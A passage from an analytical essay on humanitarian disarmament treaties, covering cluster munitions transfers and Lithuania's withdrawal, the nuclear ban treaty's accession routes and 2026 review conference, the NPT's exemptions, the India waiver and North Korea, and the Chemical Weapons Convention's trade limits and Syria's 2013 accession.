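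Germany probably did not "transfer" the shells in the convention's sense. Article 2 defines a transfer as involving a change of ownership and control as well as physical movement, and Germany never owned them. It is harder to say whether Germany assisted a transfer. About 35 states have said that the convention prohibits both transit and the storage of foreign stocks, and German law forbids moving cluster munitions into, out of or through the country. However, the agreement governing US forces in Germany appears to place American stocks outside German jurisdiction and control. A government could also argue that hosting an ally's depot is the kind of military cooperation Article 21 permits.

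That last argument seems weak for these shipments. Article 21 was meant to let soldiers from different countries fight together, and Germany was not fighting beside the United States in Ukraine. Norway and Britain had avoided the problem because the United States removed its cluster munitions from both countries in 2010. But the convention has no court or inspectorate to settle the matter. A party could send Germany a formal request for clarification, which Germany would have 28 days to answer, and a meeting of the parties could then suggest a way to resolve it. The Coalition's researchers took Germany off their list of states that regard transit as banned.

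A larger deal raised a similar question in 2026. The Congressional Record (2026) for 6 August contains a notice that Türkiye, also a non-party, wanted to transfer 2,524 M26 rockets and 47,000 cluster shells to Ukraine through several companies, one of them Bulgarian. Together with 70 missiles listed in a separate notice, these weapons hold just over ten million submunitions, according to bianet's *Turkey plans to send cluster munitions to Ukraine, US congress records show*. Bulgaria is a party, and Article 9 requires each party to prevent and punish banned activity by persons under its jurisdiction. If the Bulgarian company took part, Bulgaria would have more trouble than Germany claiming that the matter was outside its control. Nazli (2026), in *Ankara ‘incompetence’ exposes sensitive US arms sale to Ukraine*, reported in September that the US Congress had let its objection period pass and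 that negotiations over the sale were continuing.

### Lithuania's withdrawal and the current membership

On 6 March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It cited regional security concerns, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition (2025). The coalition's director, Tamar Gabelnick, objected that a state was abandoning the convention because it might soon have to apply the ban. The convention has the same exit rule as the landmine ban, so Lithuania could not have left during a war.

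Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) lists 112 parties to the convention, and its headline figure of 124 "members" also includes 12 signatories. Vanuatu joined in September 2025, and Timor-Leste signed a declaration of intent to join at the review conference in Laos a year later. Seventy-four parties attended that conference, according to VietnamPlus' *Vientiane Action Plan on cluster munitions adopted*. The official working paper for the meeting (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026) claimed that the norm against the weapon had grown stronger, but acknowledged that new members were joining more slowly and that use, transfer and production continued.

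### How a nuclear-armed state could join the nuclear ban

The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids its parties to develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to host another state's. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations, but Article 4 sets out two ways for them to join.

A state may disarm first and join afterwards. It must then cooperate with an international authority, which the parties are to designate, to verify that it has irreversibly ended its weapons programme. It must also accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency to show that it is not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

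A state may also join while it still has its weapons, but it must take them out of operational status immediately and destroy them under a legally binding plan with fixed dates. In 2022 the parties set a limit of ten years for destroying the weapons, which can be extended by up to five. They gave a state that hosts another state's weapons 90 days to have them removed.

Under the second route, a state would become a party before giving up its stock, as it would have under the nine-year deferral that the United States wanted in the landmine talks. But the American proposal would have kept the mines available for use in the meantime, whereas a nuclear-armed state would have to stand its weapons down on its first day as a party. The routes in Article 4 set out how a willing state would disarm, but give an unwilling state no new reason to do so. Article 4 also doesn't make one state's disarmament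 depend on another's, so if Pakistan joined alone, it would have to disarm whatever India did.

On 7 July 2017, the day the negotiating conference adopted the treaty, the United States, Britain and France jointly declared that they did not intend ever to join it and would not accept any claim that it reflected or contributed to customary law. Russia and China joined them in a similar statement in October 2018, so all five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-armed had taken the same position. India and Pakistan, which also have nuclear weapons, made similar declarations when the treaty entered into force in January 2021.

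These protests may show that the ban worries the states that made them, as some of its supporters believe. But objecting takes almost no effort and would help these states claim to be persistent objectors if a customary ban ever formed.

### The first Review Conference

The parties to the nuclear ban held their first Review Conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. The treaty had 75 parties by then. According to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, 26 signatories and 46 observer states also took part, bringing the total to almost 150 of the UN's 193 members. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away.

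The conference made more progress on the damage from past nuclear tests than on existing arsenals. The parties agreed on a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by more than 2,000 test explosions with governments and organisations willing to pay for help. They postponed a decision on a trust fund for victims and for cleaning up contaminated land. In their declaration, they called for an immediate end to reliance on nuclear weapons in military doctrine, but the states with such doctrines did not attend.

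### Stigma, finance and pressure on allies

Campaigners for these bans do not usually expect the main possessors to join soon. They argue that a ban makes a weapon disreputable, discourages banks from financing it, and makes possessors' allies less willing to help with it, until possessors decide that keeping it is no longer worthwhile. Bower made a similar case about landmines. Critics reply that the possessors keep their weapons despite the bans.

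The best evidence for the cluster munitions ban is its members' own record. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the Coalition's annual report, says that 42 parties have destroyed all the stocks they declared, a total of 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions. No party has declared stocks left to destroy. Six parties keep small numbers for training and research, and Germany keeps the most, with 50 munitions. No party is confirmed to have used cluster munitions since 2008, though the researchers could not identify who used them in Mali, a party, in May 2026.

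Destroying stockpiles also limits what countries outside the treaty can obtain. Germany finished destroying its cluster munitions in 2015, so it had none to send when Ukraine needed artillery ammunition after 2022. The ban did not stop the United States from supplying Ukraine, but it probably reduced the number of other possible suppliers.

The effect of stigma on outsiders looks much weaker. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine all used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026. According to Reuters' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine*, Russia maintains that they are lawful and that the harm comes from improper use. The Coalition recorded 1,063 people killed or injured in 2025, at least 927 of them in Ukraine. In December 2025, 25 non-parties voted for the UN General Assembly's yearly resolution supporting the convention, which suggests that the norm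 has some appeal beyond the convention's members. But the United States voted against the resolution for the first time, joined only by Russia.

Some governments have also reversed their earlier restraint. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making cluster munitions, yet The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports new production there under a three-year contract with the United States. Türkiye proposed the sale to Ukraine after long declaring that it would neither use nor transfer the weapons. Both governments had shown restraint when it was easy, and the convention could not hold them to it because neither had joined.

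The financial argument has led to laws, but its effect on production is harder to establish. Wareham counted 11 parties that explicitly ban investment in cluster munitions and at least 38 parties and signatories that regard such investment as forbidden assistance, though a few parties disagree. All 18 countries that still make the weapons, or reserve the right to, are outside the convention, and a ban on investment in Europe can have little effect on a factory that depends on orders from its own government. The nuclear ban does not mention investment, so any duty to avoid it depends on the same disputed reading of "assist".

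Allies are probably the most promising target, because they can join a ban and still matter to the possessor. The removal of American cluster munitions from Norway and Britain is consistent with this, but the Miesau depot shows how an ally can oppose a weapon in public and apparently let it pass through. The nuclear ban has less influence through allies. Italy hosts dozens of American warheads, according to PeaceLink's *Proibizione armi nucleari*, and would have to send them away if it joined, but it has chosen to stay out.

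Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said the Review Conference had nonetheless affected the nuclear powers. She pointed out that Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before, and that France had widened its compensation law for test victims during the conference. The timing suggests a link but does not show that the treaty caused either decision. Both decisions concern old tests, and neither government gave up any warheads.

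The president of the UN General Assembly said that more than 12,000 nuclear warheads remain and that the number will probably rise, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026). The nuclear ban has not led to the destruction of any warheads, because no state that had nuclear weapons in 2017 has joined. South Africa, which chaired the Review Conference, had dismantled its small arsenal decades earlier. Five years is a short time to judge a theory about slow changes in opinion. Still, the nuclear ban has never had members with large stocks to destroy, as the cluster ban did from the beginning.

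*Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026) reports that states discussing autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention, met again in Geneva in autumn 2026. They too must choose between a consensus forum that includes the major military powers and a stricter treaty that those powers may not join.

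## The Non-Proliferation Treaty's permitted arsenals, late joiners and holdouts

The NPT exempts the first five states to test nuclear weapons from its ban on having them, and all five eventually joined. The later bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons made no such exception, and most major possessors stayed out. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Is the non proliferation treaty heading toward its twilight years*, only India, Israel, Pakistan, North Korea and South Sudan are now outside the NPT. All except South Sudan, which became independent in 2011, have nuclear weapons.

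### The 1967 cut-off

Article IX defines a "nuclear-weapon State" as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, so it must renounce nuclear weapons under Article II and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear material under Article III.

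The cut-off fell eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature in July 1968, so no government could qualify by rushing to test a bomb before signing, or by testing one later. China qualified because it had first tested in October 1964, two years after it defeated India in a border war. India had a nuclear programme but had not tested. Admitting India as a sixth nuclear-weapon state would require amending the treaty, which needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's board.

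In return for renouncing nuclear weapons, the other members received two main promises. One, in Article IV, recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to help with equipment, materials and knowledge. But a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so a member can come close to a weapon without clearly breaking the treaty.

Article VI requires every party to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that parties must both hold these negotiations and conclude them, but no one can enforce this against the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. The other members had their best chance to press for more in 1995, when the treaty's first 25 years ended and the parties had to decide whether to extend it. They extended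 it indefinitely, giving up the threat of letting it lapse.

Before the treaty existed, India argued that both nuclear and non-nuclear states should make sacrifices. The UN General Assembly endorsed that idea in 1965, calling for "an acceptable balance" of responsibilities between them. India thought the final text fell far short of this and called it discriminatory. The treaty let the five nuclear states keep their weapons and exempted their military plants from the inspections that everyone else had to accept. The best-known version of India's complaint is *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, a 1998 essay in *Foreign Affairs* by Jaswant Singh, who soon became India's foreign minister. He asked why weapons that supposedly kept the five secure should be dangerous in Indian hands.

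The objection to the treaty's unequal terms is sound, but it does not show that India should have nuclear weapons. If the parties had recognised India as a sixth nuclear-weapon state, the treaty would have been just as unequal for the remaining members, and probably harder to defend to Pakistan.

### What moved the late joiners

Several states that had rejected the treaty for decades joined it between 1991 and 1998, as did three newly independent states. None received a new exemption.

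South Africa acceded in July 1991, after secretly building six nuclear bombs and then dismantling them. It had decided to disarm before it decided to join. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme to parliament in March 1993, explaining that South Africa had built the bombs when it feared Soviet expansion in southern Africa and expected no outside help. By 1989 Cuban troops were leaving Angola, Namibia was moving towards independence and the Cold War was ending. He said the bombs had become an obstacle to better foreign relations. Some historians suspect that the white government also did not want to leave them to a government led by the African National Congress.

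China joined in March 1992 and France that August, and neither gave up any warheads. Both had taken more than twenty years to join, although the exemption meant that membership required little of them. France had said in 1968 that it would behave as if it were a member, so its accession changed little. China had long denounced the treaty as discriminatory, although it was one of the states the treaty favoured. Its government wanted to repair its reputation after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Joining also gave both countries a say in the 1995 decision on extending the treaty.

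Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine became independent in 1991 with Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory. Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range warheads, more than Britain, France and China combined, though Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In a protocol signed in Lisbon in May 1992, all three promised to join the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states. Belarus did so in 1993 and Kazakhstan in February 1994.

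Ukraine held out for better terms. In January 1994 Russia agreed to supply fuel for Ukraine's power reactors in exchange for the warheads, and the United States offered money to help dismantle the missiles. Ukraine joined the treaty on 5 December 1994, the day the United States, Britain and Russia signed the Budapest Memorandum, in which they promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Russia broke that promise in 2014 and again in 2022. The memorandum did not commit the United States or Britain to defend Ukraine, and a state considering a similar bargain today would have good reason to ask for more than assurances. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) reports that Belarus was taking part in Russian exercises in the delivery of nuclear munitions in May 2026.

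Argentina and Brazil had competing nuclear programmes, parts of which were closed to inspectors. After civilians replaced the military governments of both countries in the 1980s, the two presidents began visiting each other's nuclear sites, and in September 1990 Brazil's president, Fernando Collor, publicly closed a shaft that the military had dug for a nuclear test. In 1991 the two countries created a joint agency in which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. They also accepted full IAEA inspection. Argentina joined the NPT in February 1995 and Brazil in September 1998. By then membership added few new duties and made foreign technology easier to buy.

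Most of these states joined after their security situation or government had changed, and the treaty gave them a recognised way to confirm a choice they had largely made. Ukraine is the clearest example of a state that bargained over the terms. India's position did not change in the same way, since China legally kept its weapons as a member of the treaty and Pakistan was building its own.

### The 1974 test and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

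On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied on the understanding that India would use it peacefully. The United States had supplied heavy water for it. India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". That claim was less strange then than it sounds now, because Article V of the NPT provides for sharing the benefits of peaceful explosions. But a peaceful device works in the same way as a bomb, and few other governments were convinced.

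India had not broken the NPT, since it had never joined, but the main exporters could still change their own practices. In 1975 seven of them, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Canada, began meeting in London to agree on common rules for nuclear sales. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France was still outside the NPT but could take part because the meetings were not limited to treaty members. The group has no treaty of its own. Its members decide by consensus and apply the guidelines through their own export laws.

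The group's first guidelines, published in 1978, required inspection of the items a member sold. In 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, the group's members agreed to sell reactors and fuel to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if it accepted IAEA inspection of all its nuclear activities, an arrangement called full-scope safeguards. India counted as a non-nuclear-weapon state under the 1967 cut-off and could not accept full inspection without exposing its weapons programme, so it could buy very little. At the 1995 conference, the NPT's members endorsed the same condition for new sales.

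The rule delayed India's nuclear power programme but did not stop its weapons programme. India built its own reactors, mostly on a Canadian design, and ran short of uranium. By 2008 many of its power reactors were running at about half capacity.

### Tests, sanctions and an American offer

India tested five more devices on 11 and 13 May 1998 and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state. Pakistan responded with its own tests on 28 and 30 May. In Resolution 1172, the UN Security Council condemned the tests but imposed no sanctions. It urged both countries to join the NPT without conditions and recalled that neither could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

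American law required sanctions on India and Pakistan after their 1998 nuclear tests. The United States cut off most aid, military sales and government loans to both countries and opposed World Bank lending to them. Within about two months Congress had exempted farm exports, partly because American growers wanted to sell wheat to Pakistan. President George W. Bush lifted most of the remaining measures in September 2001, when he needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, although neither country had joined the NPT or given up any weapons.

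Bush then reversed American policy towards India. In a joint statement of 18 July 2005, he told Prime Minister Manmohan Singh that he would seek "full civil nuclear energy cooperation" and would ask Congress and other suppliers to change their rules. His government saw India as a democratic counterweight to China and a large market for reactors. India promised to separate its civilian nuclear sites from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspectors, continue its moratorium on testing, and keep enrichment and reprocessing technology from states that did not already have it. It also agreed to follow the suppliers' guidelines on its own exports.

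Under its separation plan of March 2006, India would put 14 of its 22 power reactors, built or under construction, under permanent inspection by 2014. Six of the 14 were already subject to inspection because they were foreign-supplied, so the plan added eight. The other eight power reactors stayed outside inspection, as did India's breeder reactors, which can produce large amounts of plutonium. India would decide for itself whether each future reactor was civilian or military. It also agreed to shut down CIRUS, the reactor that produced the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test, in 2010.

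Congress changed American law in December 2006, and the IAEA's board approved an inspection agreement with India on 1 August 2008. The last obstacle was the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which by then had 45 members, any one of which could block a change. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand led a group of doubters who wanted the waiver to end automatically if India tested again and to exclude the technology for enriching uranium and separating plutonium. India's foreign minister restated India's moratorium on testing on 5 September, and after heavy American pressure the group approved the waiver the next day.

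The waiver lets members sell nuclear goods to India for use in inspected civilian plants, without requiring inspection of all of India's nuclear facilities. It cites India's commitments as its basis but sets no automatic penalty for breaking them. Members consult if one of them thinks circumstances require it. Members that had doubts about the waiver got some of what they wanted in 2011, when the group agreed to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology only to NPT members.

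### Was the India waiver a good bargain?

The case for the waiver starts from the fact that thirty years of restrictions had not disarmed India and that more were unlikely to. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, supported the deal because it would bring India closer to the system of inspections and export controls. India had also been a fairly careful exporter, even though no treaty required it. The waiver gave India something to lose if it tested again, and it has not tested since 1998.

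Critics objected most to the message that India's waiver sent to NPT members. South Africa, Argentina and Brazil had accepted inspection of all their nuclear activities and renounced nuclear weapons, and easier access to nuclear trade was part of what they received in return. India obtained much of the same access while keeping its weapons. It also did not have to accept Article VI, so in this respect its terms were better than those of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. The waiver was hard to reconcile with the condition for new sales that NPT members had endorsed in 1995.

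The second objection was that India could import fuel for its civilian reactors and save its scarce domestic uranium for weapons. The Indian strategist K. Subrahmanyam had cited this as an advantage of the deal in 2005. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that India had 60 to 70 warheads in 2008 and about 180 in 2025. But its estimates for Pakistan, which had no waiver, rose from about 60 to 170 over the same years. Rivalry between the two countries and India's fear of China probably explain more of the growth than imported fuel does.

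No NPT member has left the treaty over the waiver, though some critics feared that this would happen. The commercial gain was smaller than the waiver's supporters had expected. India bought uranium from several countries, including Kazakhstan and Canada, but its 2010 law on liability for nuclear accidents deterred American reactor companies for years. The United States had put much diplomatic effort into the deal, but other suppliers gained more from it.

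Pakistan asked for the same treatment, arguing that suppliers should set criteria that any state outside the NPT could meet rather than make an exception for India by name. The United States refused, chiefly because of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's weapons programme, who had admitted in 2004 to selling nuclear technology abroad. His network had supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. That record was a strong reason to treat the two countries differently in 2008, but it is a weaker reason for refusing to state any criteria, since without them Pakistan has no way to earn better terms.

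Pakistan cited the waiver when it blocked talks on a treaty to end the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons. In 2016 India and Pakistan applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group within days of each other. China insisted that the group first agree on how to treat any applicant outside the NPT, and neither got in.

China also supplied Pakistan directly, having agreed to build reactors at Chashma before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. Members accepted that it could honour existing contracts. In 2010 it emerged that China would build two more reactors there. China claimed that the earlier agreement covered them, but the United States disputed this. China then built two much larger reactors near Karachi, which began operating in 2021 and 2022. All these reactors are under IAEA inspection, with safeguards similar to those on India's imports, but the group never approved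 the sales. China might have made them anyway, but after the group exempted India in 2008, other members found it difficult to argue that a state outside the NPT could not buy reactors.

### Israel and North Korea

Israel has faced far less pressure than North Korea, although neither accepts the treaty's limits. Israel built its weapons using a reactor that France helped build at Dimona in the 1950s and 1960s. Outside experts estimate that it has about 90 warheads, though it has never confirmed having any. According to historians who have studied the declassified American records, President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding in 1969 that the United States would stop pressing Israel to join the NPT as long as Israel neither tested a weapon nor announced that it had one.

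Israel has faced some consequences for staying outside the treaty. The Security Council called on it in 1981 to put its nuclear sites under IAEA inspection, and the suppliers' rule of 1992 applies to it as it once did to India. But Israel has no nuclear power stations that need fuel, and the Council has never imposed sanctions over its weapons. NPT members keep raising the issue. At a preparatory meeting in 2024, according to a UN record, one group complained that a draft summary had left out its call for all parties to increase pressure on Israel to join.

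North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and then broke its rules. It delayed its inspection agreement until 1992, and inspectors soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would withdraw.

Article X lets a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must notify the other parties and the Security Council three months in advance and describe those events. No one has the power to reject its reasons. The notice period gives other governments time to negotiate or prepare a response. It is half as long as the landmine ban's, and the NPT has no rule keeping a party bound during a war.

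North Korea suspended its first notice of withdrawal in June 1993, one day before it would have taken effect. The next year it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. That agreement broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. On 10 January 2003 North Korea revived the notice and claimed it had to wait only one more day. Other governments doubted that the days served ten years earlier still counted. If they did not, the withdrawal would have taken effect in April 2003 at the earliest.

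The treaty's members have never formally settled whether North Korea left. The UN still counts it among the 191 parties, while the Padova centre lists it as a non-member. Treating it as a member lets others argue that its weapons are illegal under the treaty, but has had no visible effect on its conduct.

The Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea only after its first nuclear test, in October 2006, and not over its withdrawal from the NPT. In Resolution 1718, the Council banned trade with the country in major arms and nuclear goods and demanded that it return to the treaty. After later tests, the Council banned most of North Korea's main exports, such as coal and textiles, and capped its oil imports. North Korea had still carried out six tests by 2017. Isolation made its programme more expensive but did not end it. In 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored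 the sanctions.

Israel and North Korea have been treated differently partly because their legal positions differ. Israel never promised to renounce nuclear weapons, whereas North Korea did promise this and accepted the benefits of treaty membership before leaving. North Korea also tested weapons openly and threatened its neighbours, but India and Pakistan tested openly too, and the sanctions on them were mild and short. A state's value to the United States seems to predict its treatment at least as well as its legal record does. North Korea had no comparable backer until Russia changed its position.

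The episode exposed a weakness in Article X. A member can acquire nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, learn to use it, and then give three months' notice of withdrawal. In Resolution 1887 of 2009, the Security Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before leaving and promised to consider any future notice without delay, but the resolution does not stop a state from leaving.

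### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties review the treaty roughly every five years, and they held their eleventh review conference in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. The UN (2026) had listed universal membership and withdrawal among the expected topics, but the conference adopted no final document, so the parties reached no new agreement on either. A UN working paper on the 2024 preparatory meeting is a better guide to their usual position, and records a call on all states outside the treaty to join "without further delay and without preconditions", as non-nuclear-weapon states. India, Israel and Pakistan would therefore have to disarm to join, and the call offers them nothing new in return.

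Even the language on North Korea was dropped. Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea wanted to urge the country to abandon its weapons, but Russia objected that "this issue is closed", and Iran supported Russia, according to Sethi and Samudra. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) describes how the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, removed the most disputed paragraphs, including the one on the Korean Peninsula, at midnight before the last day. North Korea's UN ambassador said during the conference that outside rhetoric would not change his country's nuclear status.

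The immediate cause of the failure was a dispute over Iran, a member of the treaty. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Viet decided not to put the draft to the conference. It was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed text.

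Flatoff and Kimball found that the five nuclear-weapon states, though they disagreed about much else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The UN's *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists among the deletions the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. The treaty did not change, but many members accept the 1967 exemption only as temporary, and the five were unwilling to repeat that it is. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the five not to assume that other states would go on renouncing nuclear weapons if the five neglected their own obligations.

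Sethi and Samudra expect attacks by nuclear-armed states on non-nuclear ones to make non-nuclear states reconsider their security. Iran's case gives those states some reason to do so. Iran belonged to the treaty and had no bomb when the United States and Israel attacked it in June 2025 and again from February 2026. But it was not a member in good standing, because it had enriched uranium to near weapons grade and, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026), had kept inspectors out of the sites bombed in 2025. A government that wants a bomb will probably notice that North Korea, which left the treaty and built one, has not suffered such an attack. It should also notice that North Korea had enough artillery within range of Seoul to deter an attack even before its first nuclear test.

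## The Chemical Weapons Convention's trade limits on outsiders

Like the landmine and cluster munitions bans, the Chemical Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapon, but it also restricts what its parties may sell to states that stay out. These limits are part of the treaty itself, so governments could read them before deciding whether to join. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, by contrast, limited nuclear sales through informal guidelines, which it could waive for India.

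The convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. Its parties may not make, keep or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out inspections. It had 193 members in November 2026, according to *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*, a report from the Russian state news agency TASS.

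### What parties may sell to outsiders

Many poisonous chemicals have ordinary industrial uses, so a ban on a fixed list of substances would not have worked. The OPCW's official text of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps only a type and quantity that suit that purpose. An annex sorts some chemicals into three lists, called schedules, which determine how closely the OPCW inspects them and who may buy them.

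Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little use except as weapons, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX, mustard gas and the toxin ricin. A party may send them only to another party, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Both governments must normally notify the OPCW 30 days ahead, and the recipient may not pass the chemical on. The parties later relaxed the notice rule for tiny medical shipments of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that laboratories need for diagnostic tests.

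Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some civilian uses, including many precursors, the ingredients used to make poisons. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make inks and dyes, but also mustard gas. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reproduces the trade rule. Since 29 April 2000, three years after the convention entered into force, parties have been allowed to trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with one another. The rule covers both purchases and sales, so an outsider with a chemical industry loses customers as well as suppliers. The parties agreed on small exceptions for weak mixtures and for consumer goods in retail packaging.

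Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in large amounts, such as phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Parties may still sell these chemicals to an outsider if they first get an end-use certificate. A government authority in the buying country must issue the certificate, according to the OPCW's summary of members' duties (2003). It must name the end-users and state that the buyer will use the chemicals only for permitted purposes and will not resell them. Under the annex, the parties had to consider stricter measures after five years, but they have never extended the ban to Schedule 3.

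Some chemicals that can be used to make weapons are on none of the convention's schedules. In 2013 Germany acknowledged that it had approved the sale of more than 100 tonnes of chemicals to Syria in the previous decade, including hydrogen fluoride, which has many civilian uses but can also be used to make sarin. Syria had not yet joined the convention, but the trade limits did not cover these sales. More than forty governments try to close such gaps through the Australia Group, an informal body whose members control a longer list of chemicals under their own laws.

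### Did the trade limits bring in the United States?

Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997) records that the US Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997. The convention entered into force five days later. The Senate could not have prevented this by refusing, because enough other states had already ratified it.

Supporters told the Senate that staying out of the convention would hurt American exporters. A speech in the Congressional Record for 23 April cites an industry estimate of $600 million a year in lost sales. It also quotes a 1996 statement by the heads of 53 chemical companies, who feared their industry would lose its standing as "the world's preferred supplier".

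The estimate was a forecast from an industry that wanted ratification, and it equalled about one per cent of the $60 billion in annual chemical exports cited in the same speech. Although the certificates applied from the start, the Schedule 2 ban was three years away, so the Senate could have waited if it had cared only about these sales.

Opponents of the convention acknowledged that the industry had a commercial interest. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* pointed out that American chemical companies would face stricter export limits if the United States stayed out, and suggested that they also hoped to sell more to countries such as Iran. Since both sides of the debate described the same incentive, it was probably real. The trade limits gave a large industry a reason to lobby for an arms-control treaty, which is unusual.

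It is much harder to say whether the lobbying decided the vote, because there were also good security reasons to ratify. General John Shalikashvili, the country's highest-ranking officer, told the Senate that he and the other military chiefs supported the convention. The 1996 Los Angeles Times opinion article *Ratify the Chemical Weapons Treaty as a Force Against Terrorism* argued that the United States had negotiated the convention mainly for security and had involved the industry to protect American business. American law already required the army to destroy most of its chemical weapons, so joining demanded few new sacrifices and let the United States press Russia, which had the largest stock, to destroy its own.

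The date put pressure on the Senate too. If the United States had ratified late, it would have had no seat on the OPCW's first executive council and no Americans among the first inspectors. Spring (1997) called the deadline artificial in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a Heritage Foundation paper against ratification. Clinton also won over the Senate majority leader, Trent Lott, with a letter saying he would be prepared to withdraw from the convention if other countries used it to spread chemical weapons technology.

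Ratification needed 67 votes, so the trade argument would have been decisive if it had changed eight senators' votes. It is unclear from the debate whether it did. A comparison with the landmine ban, which Clinton refused to sign five months later, doesn't settle the question either. The military opposed that treaty and no large industry stood to lose from staying out, so either difference could explain the different outcome.

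### The pace of accessions

If the trade limits encouraged states to join, more should have done so as each deadline approached. The convention had 87 parties when it entered into force, about twenty more than six months earlier. Pakistan, Iran and Russia joined in October and November 1997, more than two years before the Schedule 2 ban began. They were probably responding to each other and to the United States at least as much as to the trade rules.

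About a dozen states joined in 2000, the year the Schedule 2 ban began, compared with about eight in 1999 and four in 2001. Kazakhstan, Colombia, Malaysia and Yugoslavia submitted their papers to join in the last six weeks before the ban. Membership takes effect 30 days after submission, so some of them became members shortly after the ban began. This is the pattern one would expect from trade pressure, but it involves very few states.

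From 2003 to 2005, more than 25 states joined the convention, although no new trade limit was due. The OPCW had begun a campaign to recruit the remaining states in October 2003, and many of the new members had little chemical industry to protect. Libya joined in January 2004 as part of a wider agreement to give up its banned weapons programmes and repair relations with the United States and Britain. The trade limits probably hurried some governments that had no strong objection to joining, but they had much less effect on those that wanted chemical weapons.

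### Syria's accession under threat

Syria was one of those governments. It had been subject to the Schedule 2 ban for thirteen years when, on 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs outside Damascus. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026) puts the dead at more than 1,400, though some early counts were much lower. Syria had accepted the 1925 Geneva Protocol's ban on using poison gas, but no treaty barred it from stockpiling the gas.

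On 31 August President Obama announced that he had decided to strike Syrian government targets but would first ask Congress for approval. He seemed likely to lose the vote. On 9 September his secretary of state, John Kerry, told a reporter that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could avoid an attack by surrendering all his chemical weapons within a week. Russia, Assad's ally, took up the idea the same day. On 14 September the United States and Russia agreed on a plan for removing the weapons, and Syria acceded to the convention.

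The convention's original ten-year period for destroying stocks ended in 2007. A state that joins later must destroy its weapons as soon as possible, and the OPCW's executive council decides the order of destruction and the inspection procedures. The executive council set Syria's terms on 27 September 2013. Later that day, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2118, which obliged Syria to comply with those terms and required the OPCW to report every month. The Security Council also said it would impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria failed to comply, but any penalty needed a new vote. In 2017, Russia and China vetoed a proposed penalty.

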